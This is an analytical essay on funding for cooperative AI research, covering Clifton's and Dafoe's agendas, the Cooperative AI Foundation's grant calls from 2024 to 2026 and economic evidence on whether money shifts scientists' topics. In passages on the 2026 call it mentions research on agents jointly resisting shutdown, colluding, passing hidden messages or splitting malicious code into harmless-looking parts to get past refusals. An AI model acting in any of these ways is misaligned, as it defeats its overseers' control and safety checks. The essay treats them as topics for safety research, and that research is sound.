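| Understanding | How can rivals settle when each hides its strength and its costs? | How can an agent predict what others will do, want and believe? | Worry about conflict (Clifton); game-playing AI and research on learning preferences (Dafoe) |
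| Communication | No section of its own | Shared vocabulary, slow or narrow channels, teaching, deception | Multi-agent research |
| Institutions | Which distribution of power is safest? | Norms, voting, auctions, reputation systems | Worry about conflict (Clifton); multi-agent research and economics (Dafoe) |
| Threats | How can a target make threats less damaging? | A possible downside of the field | Worry about conflict |
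| Learning to cooperate | How can learning agents keep to a deal and punish cheating? | Which environments teach and measure cooperation? | Multi-agent reinforcement learning |
| Decision theory | Should an agent treat its own choice as evidence about what others will choose? | A passing mention of related ideas | Philosophy, which Clifton took up because of conflict |

If nobody had worried about catastrophe, the list would probably not have included the race to commit, the safest distribution of power or the defence against threats. Communication, norms and auctions would have stayed. It is harder to say whether commitment would have. Dafoe and colleagues also cite Fearon and Powell, and they use civil wars and shifts of power between states to explain why information alone does not secure cooperation. They knew the research on war but spent most of their pages on other topics.

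The agendas are not fully independent either. For his section on learning agents, Clifton drew on experiments by Joel Leibo and Edward Hughes, who went on to co-write *Open Problems*. All three later co-wrote the report by Hammond and colleagues.

### Which agenda the money followed

Clifton's agenda and *Open Problems* both predate the $15 million, although the donor may have paid for some of Clifton's work by supporting his employer. The money could still affect what happened next. An early mission statement from the Cooperative AI Foundation refers readers to "our paper on Open Problems in Cooperative AI" and the *Nature* commentary for further details, but does not mention Clifton's agenda.

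The early plans fit that choice. The Cooperative AI Foundation intended to hold workshops at the AI conferences NeurIPS, IJCAI, AAAI and AAMAS, and to pay for new benchmark environments and measures of cooperative success. It also hoped to reach neighbouring disciplines, but it named no meetings of political scientists or philosophers, even though Clifton had marked parts of his agenda as suitable for them.

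So a donor that was probably worried about conflict paid for a foundation whose research problems came mostly from machine learning. This may have been a sensible trade. In March 2021 Clifton's colleague Stefan Torges still had to argue, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, that bargaining could fail catastrophically even between AI systems that did what their owners wanted. Machine-learning researchers could work on cooperation without accepting that argument. But a donor who paid for work on cooperation in general could not be sure of getting much research on threats.

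### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

The foundation chooses among projects using three criteria taken from effective altruism: importance, neglectedness and tractability. A line of research is important if it is likely to make advanced AI systems better at cooperating, for everyone's benefit. "Advanced" covers today's best systems and those expected over the next 10 to 20 years. Research is neglected if nobody else would do it, and tractable if researchers can make progress on it. The foundation gives no weights or formula, and says it also values curiosity and serendipity.

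According to the foundation's mission statement, academics would apply the first two tests differently. A result can be important within game theory and still do little to make AI systems more cooperative. A problem that several laboratories are racing to solve may excite a scientist, but the foundation would rank it low because one of the laboratories will probably solve it without the foundation's help.

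The tests can conflict. In 2020 nobody could run an experiment on two transformative AI systems in a dispute, so Clifton's central problems rated high on importance and neglectedness but low on tractability. A simulated game for learning agents was far easier to build and score. A funder that gives tractability much weight will therefore drift towards multi-agent reinforcement learning, whatever its donor fears most. Weaver had made a similar choice when he favoured biochemistry, which already had laboratories and students, over biophysics.

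Neglectedness is the test aimed most directly at counterfactual impact, and it requires a funder to predict whether somebody else would do the work anyway. Suppose a $100,000 grant would pay for a benchmark worth $500,000 to the field. If there is a 20% chance that somebody else would have built it, the grant adds $400,000 of value on average. If the chance is 90%, it adds $50,000, half its cost. The case for the grant therefore depends on the funder's estimate of that chance, and a funder that makes the grant never learns whether its estimate was right.

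In 2020, other researchers also seemed to be moving towards cooperative AI. In *Artificial Intelligence & Cooperation*, Bertino, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2020) saw "a vital need" for research on AI and cooperation. Their preprint is dated 10 December, five days before the current draft of *Open Problems*. Dafoe and colleagues knew of this work and thought it dealt mostly with cooperation between humans and machines. They also wrote that multi-agent reinforcement learning seemed to be "naturally reorienting" towards games in which the players share a goal, such as the card game Hanabi, and that research on mixed motives was growing too.

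Their evidence of neglect was weaker than it looks. Their citation count shows that machine learning paid more attention than economics to games of pure conflict, but at least 85% of machine-learning papers' references to multi-agent work were to work on other topics, though the keywords used for the count would have missed many papers of every kind.

Cooperation between AI agents would probably have grown as a topic without the $15 million. Threats and bargaining failure were more likely to be neglected, since neither of these trends was moving research towards them. Clifton's list would therefore have done better on neglectedness, but Dafoe's was more tractable.

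A funder also affects whether the work it is considering would happen without its money, which is what it is trying to forecast. Once it announces money for a problem, other funders may leave the problem to it, or may decide the problem is respectable and fund it too. The foundation could at least test its forecasts. Its staff could record, for every proposal, the chance that the work will happen without them, and then check three years later whether the work in the rejected proposals was done.

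### One capability, two uses: commitment

The ability to make credible commitments appears in both agendas, and it shows why a funder might want a fourth rule. In a game that Dafoe and colleagues use, two AI agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1.5 points and the other loses half a point. As with the two shops competing for a single day, each does better by defecting, so both defect and get nothing. Talking first does not help, because either agent could promise to cooperate and then defect.

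If A can bind itself to cooperate exactly when B does, B can no longer get 1.5. B gets 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, so it cooperates, and both agents are better off.

A can use the same device for extortion. In an example from Clifton's agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, A demands something from B. If B gives in, A gains 5 points and B loses 5. If B refuses and A carries out its threat, B loses 10 and A loses 2. Without the device, B can safely refuse, because A would only lose points by carrying out the threat. But if A has bound itself to attack whenever B refuses, B must choose between losing 5 and losing 10, so it gives in.

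The outcome can be worse if B has the device too. B may have bound itself to refuse all demands, hoping to deter threats. If A has already bound itself to attack, A attacks, and the two lose 12 points between them. Each has a reason to commit before the other does, like two drivers heading for a collision who both throw out their steering wheels to make the other swerve. Clifton calls this a commitment race.

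He also describes a possible defence, which he calls a surrogate goal. B appoints a representative that acts as if it cared about something B does not actually value. B arranges for A to lose slightly less by attacking this invented goal, 1.9 points instead of 2, so A directs its threats at it. The representative gives in as often as B would have, so A is no worse off. But if bargaining breaks down and A attacks, B loses nothing instead of 10 points. This works only if A believes that the representative will act on the invented goal, so the defence also needs credible commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk has since planned research on a wider family of such changes, "safe Pareto improvements", which leave every party better off whatever strategy each began with.

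### Does cooperation research help the wrong side?

If the same commitment device can be used for both deals and extortion, a charity that funds better ones may be helping extortionists. The other cooperative capabilities can also be misused. An agent that understands its partner well can find a fair bargain or a weakness to exploit, and an agent that has learned how to win trust can abuse it.

Dafoe and colleagues raised this objection against their own programme. In reply, they hypothesized that large, widespread gains in cooperative skill tend to do more good than harm. Cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, while harm to outsiders is a secondary effect. Gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who both take lessons stay evenly matched. Over the long run of evolution and history, large cooperative groups also seem to have done better than small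 predatory ones.

The chess argument is the weakest of these, and Clifton's example shows why. When both agents gain the power to commit, the effects can add up to a loss of 12 points that neither could have caused alone, rather than cancelling out. Dafoe and colleagues partly concede this, saying that the argument holds best for coercion that only transfers wealth. For destructive coercion, they rely on deterrence and cite the restraint of nuclear powers. But deterrence has so far held between governments that had decades to learn about each other, which is only limited reassurance about machines that might commit within seconds.

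The foundation's answer is a rule it calls differential progress. It wants to support research that advances capabilities that raise social welfare in many settings more than it advances those that are also useful for deception, manipulation or threats. Its mission statement uses commitment as an example. Because the rule is comparative, a project that helps extortionists a little could still qualify if it helps honest negotiators much more.

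The early mission statement does not include this rule. In early 2022 the Cooperative AI Foundation hosted a seminar on differential progress by Clifton and Sammy Martin, and the later statement refers readers to a recent seminar on the idea. The conflict agenda does seem to have influenced the foundation here. Clifton may only have sped up the change, since *Open Problems* had already raised the question of which capabilities are more useful for cooperation than for coercion.

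The rule is hard to apply. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that contracts, which bind only those who agree to them, may favour cooperation more than devices that one agent can use alone. Banning the second kind would rule out extortion, but also the promise that helped A and B in the first game. One example in their paper has features of both. Some US states have promised to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states do the same. Each state binds itself separately, but together the promises work like a contract. Contracts can also do harm, as when sellers sign one to fix prices.

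Defenders of the field can also argue that companies will build these capabilities whatever a charity does. That may be true, but it makes a grant to develop them hard to justify under the neglectedness test, because the grant would do little good as well as little harm. The charity should then pay only for work that influences how the capabilities develop.

The Cooperative AI Foundation has moved some way in this direction. Its guidance for applicants treats an agent's propensities, or what it tends to do, as a separate research subject from what it can do. For example, an agent might be able to make threats but rarely make them. The foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics*, written for a later call, excludes work that mainly increases AI agents' general cooperative capabilities without a clear safety motivation. The foundation has also invited research on how far it is possible to develop beneficial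 capabilities ahead of harmful ones, so it could fund work showing that one of its own selection rules does not work.

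## What the calls for proposals ask for and exclude

The Cooperative AI Foundation had to tell applicants which problems it would fund, whereas Clifton and Dafoe could list any problem they liked. Between 2024 and 2026, the foundation's funding scope became much narrower. Research on learning agents in simple repeated games was eligible in 2024 and 2025, but the call that the foundation issued with four partners in June 2026 excluded it. That call also excluded building AI tools to help people negotiate.

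### The 2024 call

Vota (2024), in *Apply Now*, summarised the foundation's requirements for readers of a blog on technology and development. A project had to address a cooperation problem involving AI, its results had to be potentially relevant to the most advanced systems, and it had to contribute to AI that benefits society. Four sample questions went with these rules:

- How can researchers evaluate the properties of large language models that affect cooperation?
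- Do special features of AI systems, such as the ease of copying them, affect cooperation?
- How can AI improve cooperation between humans on a large scale?
- Which ways of shaping AI systems' training and interactions lead to more cooperation, or to less?

The example topics in the Cooperative AI Foundation's grant call included questions that a game theorist, an engineer who trains agents or a specialist in mediation could work on. The list was only a guide. On the page for its first PhD fellowships, the foundation referred students to the list but told them not to be put off if their topic was missing.

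The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025* explains that the foundation deliberately made the scope "as inclusive as possible" within what it considers cooperative AI. Over four deadlines, the foundation funded three proposals, worth about £660,000 in total, and asked for revisions to two more. It spent less than half of its grants budget for the year. Most applicants' proposals still fell outside the scope, and many of those inside it did not match the foundation's priorities.

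The foundation therefore did not make all its priorities clear in its 2024 call. An applicant could meet every published requirement and still have little chance of funding, without being able to tell why.

### The 2025 call

For the next round, the foundation told applicants to propose work only in eight research areas. Caltech's *Cooperative AI Research Grants 2025*, a notice for the university's own staff and students, lists them. The two high-priority areas were the capabilities that affect cooperation and the propensities that affect it. The others were incentives for AI agents to cooperate, AI that helps humans cooperate, collusion, the monitoring and control of networks of agents, information asymmetries and transparency, and multi-agent security.

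The high-priority areas were mostly about measurement and causes. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* gives vengefulness, spite and a preference for some concept of fairness as examples of what to measure. The foundation also wanted to know how an agent's training produces these tendencies. It warned against treating pure altruism as the goal. An agent that always cooperates is easy to exploit, so few people would want to use it.

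In *Research Grants 2025*, the Cooperative AI Foundation also set out what it did not want to fund. It had little interest in fully cooperative settings, where all agents share one objective, because it thought the most important failures occur between agents with different objectives. That hurt researchers who study teamwork in games such as Hanabi. The foundation would generally not consider work on aligning one AI agent with one person, "even if that problem technically does consist of two agents", so most alignment researchers had to look elsewhere for funding. It also doubted the value of theory that rests on very restrictive assumptions, since the results might not be informative about real systems.

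The foundation also screened proposals differently. Applicants first sent a proposal of at most two pages. The foundation accepted a higher risk of rejecting a good proposal at this stage so that its reviewers could spend more time on the best ones. Researchers whose work was at the edge of the scope now had two pages to argue that it fit.

### The 2026 joint call: money and motives

The joint call offered up to $10 million in two tiers. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, Tier 1 pays up to $300,000 for exploratory research, pilot studies and focused technical work. Tier 2 pays between $300,000 and $1 million for more ambitious or collaborative projects. Projects in both tiers last one to two years. At the maximum grant size, the full $10 million would fund 33 Tier 1 projects or 10 Tier 2 projects.

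Google DeepMind said it took part because it expects millions of agents, built by different organisations, to negotiate and trade with each other soon, and because most safety evaluations still test one model in isolation. It added that no laboratory could solve the problem alone.

The call is limited to multi-principal settings. The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners acknowledge that most current uses involve a team of agents run by one organisation, so they are funding research on settings that are only beginning to appear.

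### Three documents, each from a funder

The partners name three documents that inspired the call, and each came from one of them.

Google DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety* starts from the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, could emerge from a network of specialised systems rather than as a single system. These systems would have access to different tools, data and resources. For example, one agent might search the scientific literature, another might write code and a third might be able to spend money. Safety tests of each agent might find nothing alarming, even though the three together could run a laboratory.

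The second document, the thesis behind ARIA's research programme Scaling Trust, is more hopeful. It argues that if agents could make secure contracts with each other automatically, without a middleman, people could coordinate in new ways and society could stay pluralistic. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* describes a programme of nearly £50 million, several times the size of the joint call. ARIA funds open-source agents, reusable components for tasks such as negotiation, and fundamental research, including three centres meant to establish the field in the UK. In an earlier call, ARIA sought a partner to build the Arena, a public testing ground. It first planned to launch the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 and now expects to do so in early 2027.

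The third is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's first technical report. Besides the conflict and collusion described earlier, Hammond and colleagues cover dynamics that destabilise a whole system, as when automated traders set off one another's sales. They also cover emergent agency, in which a group behaves as though it had a goal that none of its members has, and security weaknesses that exist only because agents interact. The report came out a month after the deadline for the 2025 grants, and it covers several of the areas in that call, including collusion and multi-agent security.

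All three documents that inspired the call came from organisations with a programme to advance, though the partners also credit 13 earlier works, going back to Marvin Minsky in 1986 and including Clifton's agenda and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. A competition authority or a consumer group asked what could go wrong between millions of agents might have started with prices, or with who can afford a good agent. It is still reasonable for funders to publish their thinking before they ask for proposals, because applicants can then read it and disagree.

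### The four clusters

The partners divided the research into four clusters and put sandboxes and testbeds first. A sandbox is a closed environment in which agents can misbehave without harming anyone outside it. They reasoned that results from the other three clusters are hard to compare without realistic environments in which others can repeat an experiment. Researchers have so far relied heavily on stylised games and simulated social worlds. The partners want environments with large populations of agents, built on the best current models, that work over long periods with real tools, memory, budgets and ways to communicate.

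These requirements conflict because a simulation of 10,000 agents is expensive if each runs on a leading model. The partners therefore invite research on whether smaller models trained to imitate the leading ones can replace them. They also want testbed builders to state the conditions under which their results should not be trusted, which few people who build simulations in any science do well.

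There is a strong case for building testbeds first, but the timetable does not suit that order. The partners expect research in the later clusters to build on work in the earlier ones, yet all applicants faced the same deadline and no project may last more than two years. A team with a new method for detecting collusion cannot wait 18 months for another team to finish a simulated market, so it will probably build its own small one. The partners seem to have foreseen this, since they encourage teams to collaborate across clusters and invite requests for particular testbeds.

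The second cluster, the science of agent networks, covers how the properties of single agents affect a whole population. For instance, an agent might refuse to write malicious software, but several agents might each write a harmless-looking part of it. The partners also want to know whether a population's behaviour changes suddenly as it grows ("phase transitions") and whether agents can jointly resist being shut down.

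The third cluster concerns infrastructure, such as systems that let agents identify themselves, build a reputation and make binding commitments. ARIA's programme pays for new infrastructure, while the joint call concentrates on testing and strengthening what exists, including A2A, a protocol for communication between agents. The partners argue that once many people use a protocol, others have to use it too, so a safer rival that arrives late has little chance of being adopted. This is an argument about tractability, and it makes ARIA the more natural funder for designers of rival protocols.

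The fourth cluster, oversight and control, covers agents already in use. Projects might look for hidden messages between agents, trace a failure to the agent that started it, or design "circuit breakers" that slow down a volatile network. The methods have to work with only a partial view of what is happening, because rival companies will not open their records to each other.

### What the 2026 call rules out

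The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners list ten topics as out of scope because other channels already support them, they concern individual agents, or they fall outside the call's technical focus on whole systems. The funders do not always specify which reason applies to which topic.

The exclusion of toy systems departs most from the field's own history. The partners reject proposals that do not use agents built on leading models under realistic conditions, and they list repeated simple games and simple auctions as examples of what they exclude. Applicants can still use such games if they give "a concrete and credible methodology" for extending the results to realistic agents. This rule shuts out many game theorists, along with specialists in multi-agent reinforcement learning who train small agents from scratch. Dafoe and his co-authors had written their agenda largely for these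 specialists.

The partners have a good argument that simple games stood in for experiments nobody could run in 2020, and that by 2026 researchers could study capable agents directly. But simple games let a researcher change one thing at a time and see its effect. The Cooperative AI Foundation had also warned in 2025 against research that depends heavily on features of existing systems that later ones may lack, and experiments on the latest models are open to that objection. The results of the pricing study by Fish and colleagues held up on a much newer model, but the study would have been a borderline case in 2026 because its simplified market gave the agents no outside tools.

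The partners also rule out solutions that rely on a single deployer who governs all the agents. If one company owned both of the online shops described earlier, it could order their pricing agents not to match each other's prices. Rival companies have no common owner to give that order. The rule excludes research on training teams of agents together or designing a central controller, even though most of today's multi-agent systems have a single deployer.

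The line between eligible and excluded work is hard to draw in places. The partners welcome circuit breakers and limits on how fast agents may act, but some institution must have the power to impose them, and a careful applicant would name it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents*, from the 2025 call, had recommended naming such an institution in proposals about designing rules. It had also excluded research that needs control over every agent's design.

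AI for human cooperation went from a listed area to an excluded one in about 18 months. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation* covered tools for negotiation, conflict resolution or policymaking if the stakes were high, as with climate change or war. The 2026 partners exclude tools meant mainly to help people cooperate, because these do not make systems of AI agents safer. Political scientists, mediators and computer scientists who work on public deliberation lose most from this change, though they have some alternatives, such as the Foresight Institute's *Coordination and accountability* call.

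The reason for the exclusion follows from the call's subject, multi-agent safety. But Dafoe and colleagues had defined cooperative AI as helping humans as well as machines, and in its 2024 strategy the Cooperative AI Foundation hoped AI might help overcome problems "ranging from international conflict to climate change". The foundation may still hope so. It was one of five partners in 2026, and it is unclear from the text which of them wanted the exclusion.

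Unequal access to agents is also out of scope. A tenant using a free agent might get a much worse deal from a landlord whose agent runs on the best model available, even if both agents are honest and secure. The partners accept that such inequality, and the concentration of power it could bring, is related to multi-agent safety, but call it "a distinct agenda". That reason is the least convincing of those given, because it would justify excluding almost any related topic. It rules out proposals from economists and computer scientists who design ways to narrow the gap. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 call, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, was more open and invited research on how differences in agents' abilities affect cooperation. A study of that kind might still qualify in 2026 if it measured the effect on a large population and did not try to reduce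 the differences.

The partners want technical work on whole systems. They exclude non-technical work, meaning purely conceptual, philosophical or policy research with no plausible route to a technical result, and they separately rule out research that advocates particular laws. These rules exclude most philosophers, lawyers and political scientists unless they join a technical team. For example, a lawyer studying who is liable when two pricing agents collude has no cluster to apply under, but could help computer scientists build a log that a court would accept as evidence. The parts of Clifton's agenda meant for philosophers and political scientists would also be unlikely to qualify.

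The other five exclusions are narrower.

- Single-agent safety includes the alignment and interpretability of one agent, and its defences against malicious web pages. A specialist in prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that an agent reads, cannot propose a better shield for one agent. The same person could study how a hijacked agent passes the instructions on to others.
- Work that mainly makes agents more capable stays out of scope however the applicant frames it. Engineers whose main result is a higher score on some task cannot qualify by adding a safety analysis at the end.
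- Methods for making an individual agent more cooperative do not qualify if the tests stop at one agent or a pair. Researchers who fine-tune models or write rules of conduct for them must also show what happens in a group.
- Applicants may not simply apply standard tools, such as reputation systems designed for people, to AI agents. A cheat's bad reputation follows him around, whereas the owner of a dishonest agent can copy it and give the copy a new name. The rule mostly affects people with a ready-made product, such as a blockchain identity system.
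- Commercial product development is excluded because the partners want to pay for work that markets would not do. Start-ups lose out, and a company may join a project but not lead it. ARIA, by contrast, accepts applications from companies of all sizes.

Set beside the two earlier calls, the 2026 text demotes what the foundation had recently valued most.

| Kind of research | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
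| Measuring how cooperative one agent is | Sample question | High priority | Only as part of research on groups |
| AI that helps people cooperate | Sample question | Listed area | Out of scope |
| Small learning agents in simple games | Eligible if relevant to advanced AI | Eligible, with reasons why the results would carry over | Out of scope without a method for extending the results |
| Effects of unequal abilities among agents | No mention | Part of a high-priority area | Possible for effects on groups; reducing unequal access is out of scope |
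| Collusion between agents | Fits a sample question | Listed area | Part of the oversight cluster |

### One proposal under three calls

Suppose a postdoctoral researcher wants £90,000 for a year's work on two small neural networks that repeatedly play the game from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* described earlier. Each network gets 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect, and a lone defector gets 1.5 points.

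Defecting gains a player half a point in any single round, but repetition can make cooperation worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that another round follows, and suppose the other player cooperates until someone defects and then always defects. Constant cooperation earns 1 + *p* + *p*² + … = 1/(1 − *p*), while defecting at once earns 1.5 and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is therefore better whenever *p* is greater than one third.

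Simple learning programs often miss this because each treats the other's behaviour as fixed and learns to defect for the extra half point. The researcher wants to try opponent shaping, in which an agent accounts for how its moves will change what the other learns.

In 2024 the proposal would have been in scope. It matches the sample question about shaping training and interactions almost exactly, and its two players have mixed motives. It would have been weakest on the requirement that results could matter for the most advanced AI. Only three proposals were funded that year, so it would probably have been rejected, but the researcher could reasonably have applied.

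In 2025 the project would have fitted the area on incentives, where the Cooperative AI Foundation mentioned opponent shaping. Its budget and length also suited a new track for early-career researchers, which allowed up to £100,000 and 12 months. But the researcher would have needed to change the plan, because the foundation wanted methods that scale to more complex agents and still work when some agents do not adopt them. It also wanted applicants to consider the harm a method could do, since an agent that can steer another's learning towards cooperation may also be able to make it give in. The applicant might instead have presented the project as a study of how training makes agents vengeful or exploitable, which would have moved it into a high-priority area. The foundation accepted multi-agent reinforcement learning there if the applicant could justify applying the results to advanced agents.

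In 2026 the same proposal is out of scope because it studies a repeated simple game and tests only a pair of agents. To qualify, the researcher could replace the networks with 200 agents built on leading language models, give them tools and lasting memories, and let them trade on behalf of different owners. The researcher could then test whether shaping by a few agents makes the whole market more cooperative or only makes those few rich.

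Using commercial language models instead of small networks would make this a different project. If each of the 200 agents makes one decision in each of 1,000 rounds, and the researcher repeats the experiment 50 times, the models must make 10 million decisions. At one cent each, these would cost $100,000, a third of the Tier 1 maximum, while the small networks could run on a single computer. The research question would also change. Commercial language models usually adapt through what they keep in memory, not by retraining while they interact, so the researcher would be studying memory and persuasion more than rules for learning.

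The funders may not have caused this change. The 2025 call already mentioned agents built on language models, and many researchers were moving to these agents because they had become so capable and widely used. The 2026 rule changed little for those researchers. It mattered more to anyone who still thought small games were the better method, because the Cooperative AI Foundation's website listed no other open funding on 24 November 2026.

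### The awards

The partners promised decisions in autumn 2026. On 24 November, the Cooperative AI Foundation's web page still listed the fund under closed applications and named no winners. Parts of the page contained placeholder text, so it may have been out of date.

Once the partners publish a list of winners, the share of the money that goes to testbeds will indicate how closely they followed their own order of priorities. Readers can also check whether any project on simple games won funding by offering a credible way to extend its results. If none did, the exception for such projects may have meant little in practice, though the list won't show whether anyone tried to use it.

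## Whether money makes researchers change topic

To qualify for the 2026 call, the researcher with two small neural networks would have had to take up a largely different project. The best evidence on how readily scientists change topic for money comes from American medicine. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) found that it takes substantial funding to get scientists to work on even slightly different topics.

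Switching costs discourage researchers from changing topic. These are the money, time and productivity they give up by moving. In biomedical science, a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000. Researchers' specialised knowledge also loses some of its value when they move, and they may prefer the work they already do.

### Targeted calls at the National Institutes of Health

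Myers used records from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. In its open competitions, scientists can propose almost any topic related to health. In its targeted calls, the NIH sets aside money for a subject it has chosen and convenes a separate panel to judge the applications. In one such call, the NIH sought new technologies to study the human microbiome, the microbes in and on the body.

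Congress suggests some of the subjects for the NIH's calls. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, it requested research on the virus, and the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a broader call on dangerous pathogens. NIH staff also told Myers that they use the calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the NIH has no active grants. Scientists may have been avoiding those areas for good reasons, and if so they would want more money to enter them than to enter an average new topic. They would probably want less than average to enter the topics Congress suggests, because Congress tends to favour diseases where the science is promising.

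To find out how far a call lay from a scientist's past work, Myers compared the texts, using the method that suggests related articles in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The method gives each topic *j* in a document *x* a weight:

*w*(*j*, *x*) = λ(*j*, *x*) / √*f*(*j*)

Here λ rises with the number of times the document mentions the topic, and *f* is how common the topic is across all documents. The method calculates the similarity of two documents by multiplying their weights for each topic and adding up the results. Other things being equal, sharing a topic found in 1 in 10,000 documents adds 100 times as much as sharing one found in 1 in 100, so two papers about dengue score as far more similar than two papers about disease.

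### The decision to apply

In Myers's model, a scientist applies to a call if the funding she can expect from it outweighs the cost of applying. Her decision depends mainly on how similar the call is to her past work, how much money it offers in total and how many rivals she expects. The price of moving to a new topic is the extra money needed to offset a given loss of similarity, for the same expected number of rivals.

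Nobody records how many rivals a scientist expected, so Myers had to estimate it. He predicted everyone's chance of applying to each call from similarity, money and other features of the call, such as its year. For each scientist, he then added up everyone else's chances and put the total back into the model as the expected competition. Bigger budgets attract more rivals, so ignoring competition would understate the appeal of money. In one version of the model, accounting for rivals raised the estimated effect of money by about 70%.

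Roughly 140,000 scientists could have applied to each call, and the average chance that any one of them did was about 1 in 1,800. In the same version of the model, one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of extra similarity raised this chance by 17.5 in 10,000, while one standard deviation of extra money raised it by 4.1 in 10,000. When Myers measured similarity in three other ways, its effect was three to six times that of money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

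### The price of a small move

Myers's main result is that scientists would need to expect four times as much NIH funding to accept a project one standard deviation further from their past work. He illustrates this with a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. An easy next project would be a trial of a dengue vaccine in the same species. Testing a DNA vaccine against SIV, the monkey relative of HIV, in that species would be one standard deviation further away. Most outsiders would hardly notice the difference between the dengue and SIV projects.

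Expected funding is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a funder can raise it by offering larger grants, better odds or both. The 2018 draft of the study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), also put the price at an extra $1 million a year, but the published abstract omits that figure.

The price depends on how one measures distance. In another version of the model, Myers used proportional changes in similarity and money, and estimated 10.9 for similarity and 6.99 for money. To offset a halving of similarity, a funder would have to multiply the call's budget by 2^(10.9/6.99), or about three. This multiplier is imprecise, and the uncertainty about similarity alone gives a range of about 1.3 to 6.5.

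When a funder triples its budget, the number of competing applicants also rises, because scientists who already work on the topic will notice the extra money and are the most likely to apply. Scientists whose work is far from the topic might then find the call no more attractive than before, unless the funder reserved some of the money for newcomers.

Within the same research area and year, first-year NIH awards were about 9% larger under targeted calls than under open competitions. When Myers compared awards to the same scientist, the difference was about 22%. Both premiums are far below four times the usual funding, and they probably attracted people who were already close to the topic.

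Scientists also change topic for reasons other than money. Myers cites work by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues, who found that scientists from neighbouring fields moved into an area after a researcher there died unexpectedly. Less competition, or the loss of a gatekeeper, may have made the area easier to enter.

### What the targeted grants produced

Myers also compared the results of about 4,900 targeted applications with those of about 29,500 open ones, mostly from around 2004. Applicants who win funding tend to publish better work than those who don't, partly because they were better scientists to begin with. To separate this from the effect of the money, he used an instrumental variable, something that changes an application's chance of funding without otherwise affecting what its author publishes.

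Winning a targeted grant raised the average standing of the journals a scientist published in by 16%, compared with 8% for an open grant. After Myers accounted for differences between projects, applicants and funding groups, both figures were 7%. The difference between the two kinds of grant was never large enough to rule out chance. He concludes that targeted research may more than make up for its extra cost because more productive scientists pursue these grants. The 2018 draft had instead found the costs and benefits of the two approaches about equal.

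A funder might not have been able to tell whether the targeted or the open applicants would publish more by reading their CVs. Before applying, both groups had averaged about 17 papers per person as first or last author, and the open applicants' papers had appeared in slightly more prominent journals. Afterwards, the targeted applicants published 10.3 such papers on average and the open applicants 9.0.

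### The pivot penalty

*The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to scientists who change topic. It covers about 26 million papers published between 1970 and 2020, along with US patents. The study compares the journals each paper cites with those its author cited in recent work, and scores the difference from 0 (the same mix of journals) to 1 (no overlap). For example, an author who used to cite two journals equally and now cites only one of them scores about 0.29.

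Hill and colleagues found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less influential their papers were. Of the papers closest to the author's earlier work, 7.4% ranked in the most cited 5% for their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those furthest away. This penalty appeared in nearly every field and at every career stage, and it has grown over the past five decades.

That pattern alone does not prove that moving causes the decline, because scientists may leave a topic when their work is going badly, and their next papers might have done poorly wherever they went. Hill and colleagues therefore also examined moves prompted by events outside a researcher's control. Some scientists had to move after journals retracted other people's papers that they had relied on. Others began studying COVID-19 when the pandemic started. The penalty appeared in both cases, which makes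 a causal explanation considerably more likely, though a retraction might also damage the reputation of everyone working on related topics.

In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous referee of an earlier version of the study praised the data but raised other explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. The referee also thought the study had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough, and questioned measuring distance by journal rather than by field. This last objection matters especially in AI, where people working on very different problems publish at the same few conferences. A vision researcher who switched to studying bargaining between agents might keep citing papers from those conferences and appear hardly to have moved.

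Citations are also a poor measure of the value of founding a field, because an early paper on multi-agent safety had few specialists to cite it, however useful it was. A funder trying to start a field might reasonably accept some weak first papers if the researchers who wrote them stay in the field and improve.

### Why the Cooperative AI Foundation underspent in 2024

In 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation made three grants, which used less than half of the year's budget, because it could not find good uses for the rest. A larger budget would not have helped unless it had attracted different applicants.

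The Cooperative AI Foundation blamed its own communication for the many proposals that were out of scope. Myers's findings suggest another reason, which is that many people will propose the work they already do, because writing a proposal takes days or weeks while changing topic can take years. Clearer instructions would stop some of them from applying, but would not give them a suitable project.

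The foundation described its outreach in 2024 as limited. It listed specific research areas for 2025 and also considered webinars, conference talks and individual advice, but did not expect to have the staff to expand this outreach much in the first half of the year. That was unfortunate, because people who already do suitable work but have never heard of cooperative AI would not see a better list on the foundation's website.

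There may also have been too few qualified researchers. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, the first fellowship round attracted 177 applications, though the foundation's impact report gives 150. This demand does not rule out a shortage, because students have not yet built a laboratory or a reputation around another subject and so can switch more easily than professors. One would expect a young field to have many keen students and few suitable professors.

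The 2025 redesign addressed this with a new track for early-career researchers. Reviewers would consider both the project's merits and whether the grant would advance a promising career. The fellowships were another way to increase the supply of researchers, but training a PhD student takes years.

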